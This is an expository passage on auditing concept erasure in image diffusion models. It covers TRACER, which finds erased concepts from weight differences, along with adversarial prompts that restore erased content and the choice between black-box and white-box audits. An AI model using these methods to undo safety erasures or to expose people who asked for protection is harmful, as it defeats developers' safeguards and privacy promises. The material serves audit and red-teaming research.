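Most attacks assume that the attacker knows what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights can reveal this. Its method, TRACER, compares the edited weights with the public original and tests which words best explain the difference, without generating any images.

UCE gives the clearest illustration of why this works. Suppose a developer erases one concept with embedding e and maps it to a destination d. Let M be e·eᵀ plus the sum of k·kᵀ over the kept concepts k. If M is invertible, solving UCE's least-squares problem gives

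W_new − W_old = W_old · (d − e) · eᵀ · M⁻¹

The change affects only inputs with a component along one direction, M⁻¹·e, which depends on the erased word. Anyone with the weights from before and after the erasure can subtract one set from the other and look for this direction. Erasing several concepts leaves several such directions. Fine-tuning methods such as ESD don't have such a simple formula, but their changes also affect some words more than others.

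TRACER first finds every matrix that changed and works out which input directions the change affects. It then passes each word in a long list through the network, rescales the results to remove what most words have in common, and measures how much of the change each word accounts for. It picks the best word, then looks for the one that accounts for the most of what is left. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the best remaining word no longer stands out clearly from the rest.

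The main object tests used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates and counted an answer as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was right every time when concepts were erased with UCE, even with 20 of them. With ESD, it was right every time for one or three concepts and 94% of the time for five. It also identified every concept erased with STEREO and AdvUnlearn, so training a model to resist attacks doesn't hide what the developer removed.

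If the original model is public, someone without the erased model's weights could still generate pictures of each candidate concept with both models and see which concepts have disappeared. Deng and colleagues tested this as a baseline and gave it the number of erased concepts. It found the right concept in 82% of cases when ESD had erased one, but only 16% of the concepts when ESD had erased five. Erasure often damages related concepts too, which makes the real targets hard to pick out. The method is also slower than TRACER, which takes seconds, because it needs new pictures for every candidate.

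Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who erases the faces of a few people who asked for protection, after which the weights could reveal who those people were. This threat is plausible but untested, because they left faces out of their experiments when the erasure methods they tried damaged too much of the model's other output. TRACER also needs the original weights and a list that includes the erased concept. In the experiments, each erased model differs from its original only by the erasure, so the concept might be harder to identify if the developer had also retrained the model for other reasons.

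The same technique could help someone check a developer's promise to erase a concept. For example, an artist who had asked a developer to remove her style could look for her name in the difference between two releases. Finding it would show that the developer had tried to erase the style, but she would still need to attack the model to learn whether the erasure worked.

### The choice for an auditor

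*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in general, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a system gives concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice, works regardless of the system's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of granting more access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that black-box access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Such access can be necessary without being sufficient, so the two positions are compatible. Their topics include adversarial attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning, and research on erased models gives examples of what access to the weights adds to each.

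In the benchmark by Weng and colleagues, Receler withstood most adversarial prompts but not words learned with access to the weights. An auditor with only the text results might have concluded that the erasure was robust. BEAP later recovered golf balls from another Receler model using text alone, so the earlier text test had missed a weakness that ordinary users could exploit.

SAE-Audit located blocks of the network where restoring the original model's activations brings back cats. A developer could use this to decide what to edit next, whereas a successful prompt shows only that the model can still generate the concept. Fine-tuning can test whether an erasure survives retraining, which prompts alone can't do.

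Komaei Koma and colleagues argue for attacks that need less access. They say that earlier attacks need the weights, details of the model's architecture or its text encoder, or else produce gibberish that a simple filter would reject. An attack that uses only readable prompts and returned pictures avoids these objections, and its success shows a risk that any user of the service could cause, whereas a white-box attack may depend on an input that no user can supply. If a closed service accepts only text, for example, restoring the golf ball with an inverted latent reveals something about the model but does not show an immediate threat.

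The right test therefore depends on how the developer will release the model. For open weights, a black-box audit leaves out the easiest attacks. For a closed service, black-box tests should come first, with as many attempts as a persistent user could make. White-box tests are still worthwhile, because an auditor has limited time and the service may face millions of users. If a gradient search finds nothing, a user with a text box is less likely to succeed, although BEAP's results against UnlearnDiffAtk show that this isn't guaranteed.

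Auditors would often need the original model as well as the erased one. Without it, they can't measure how often the concept appeared before erasure or run several of the most informative tests. A company that shares only the erased weights may call that white-box access, but auditors still can't run SAE-Audit, diffusion completion or CSR.
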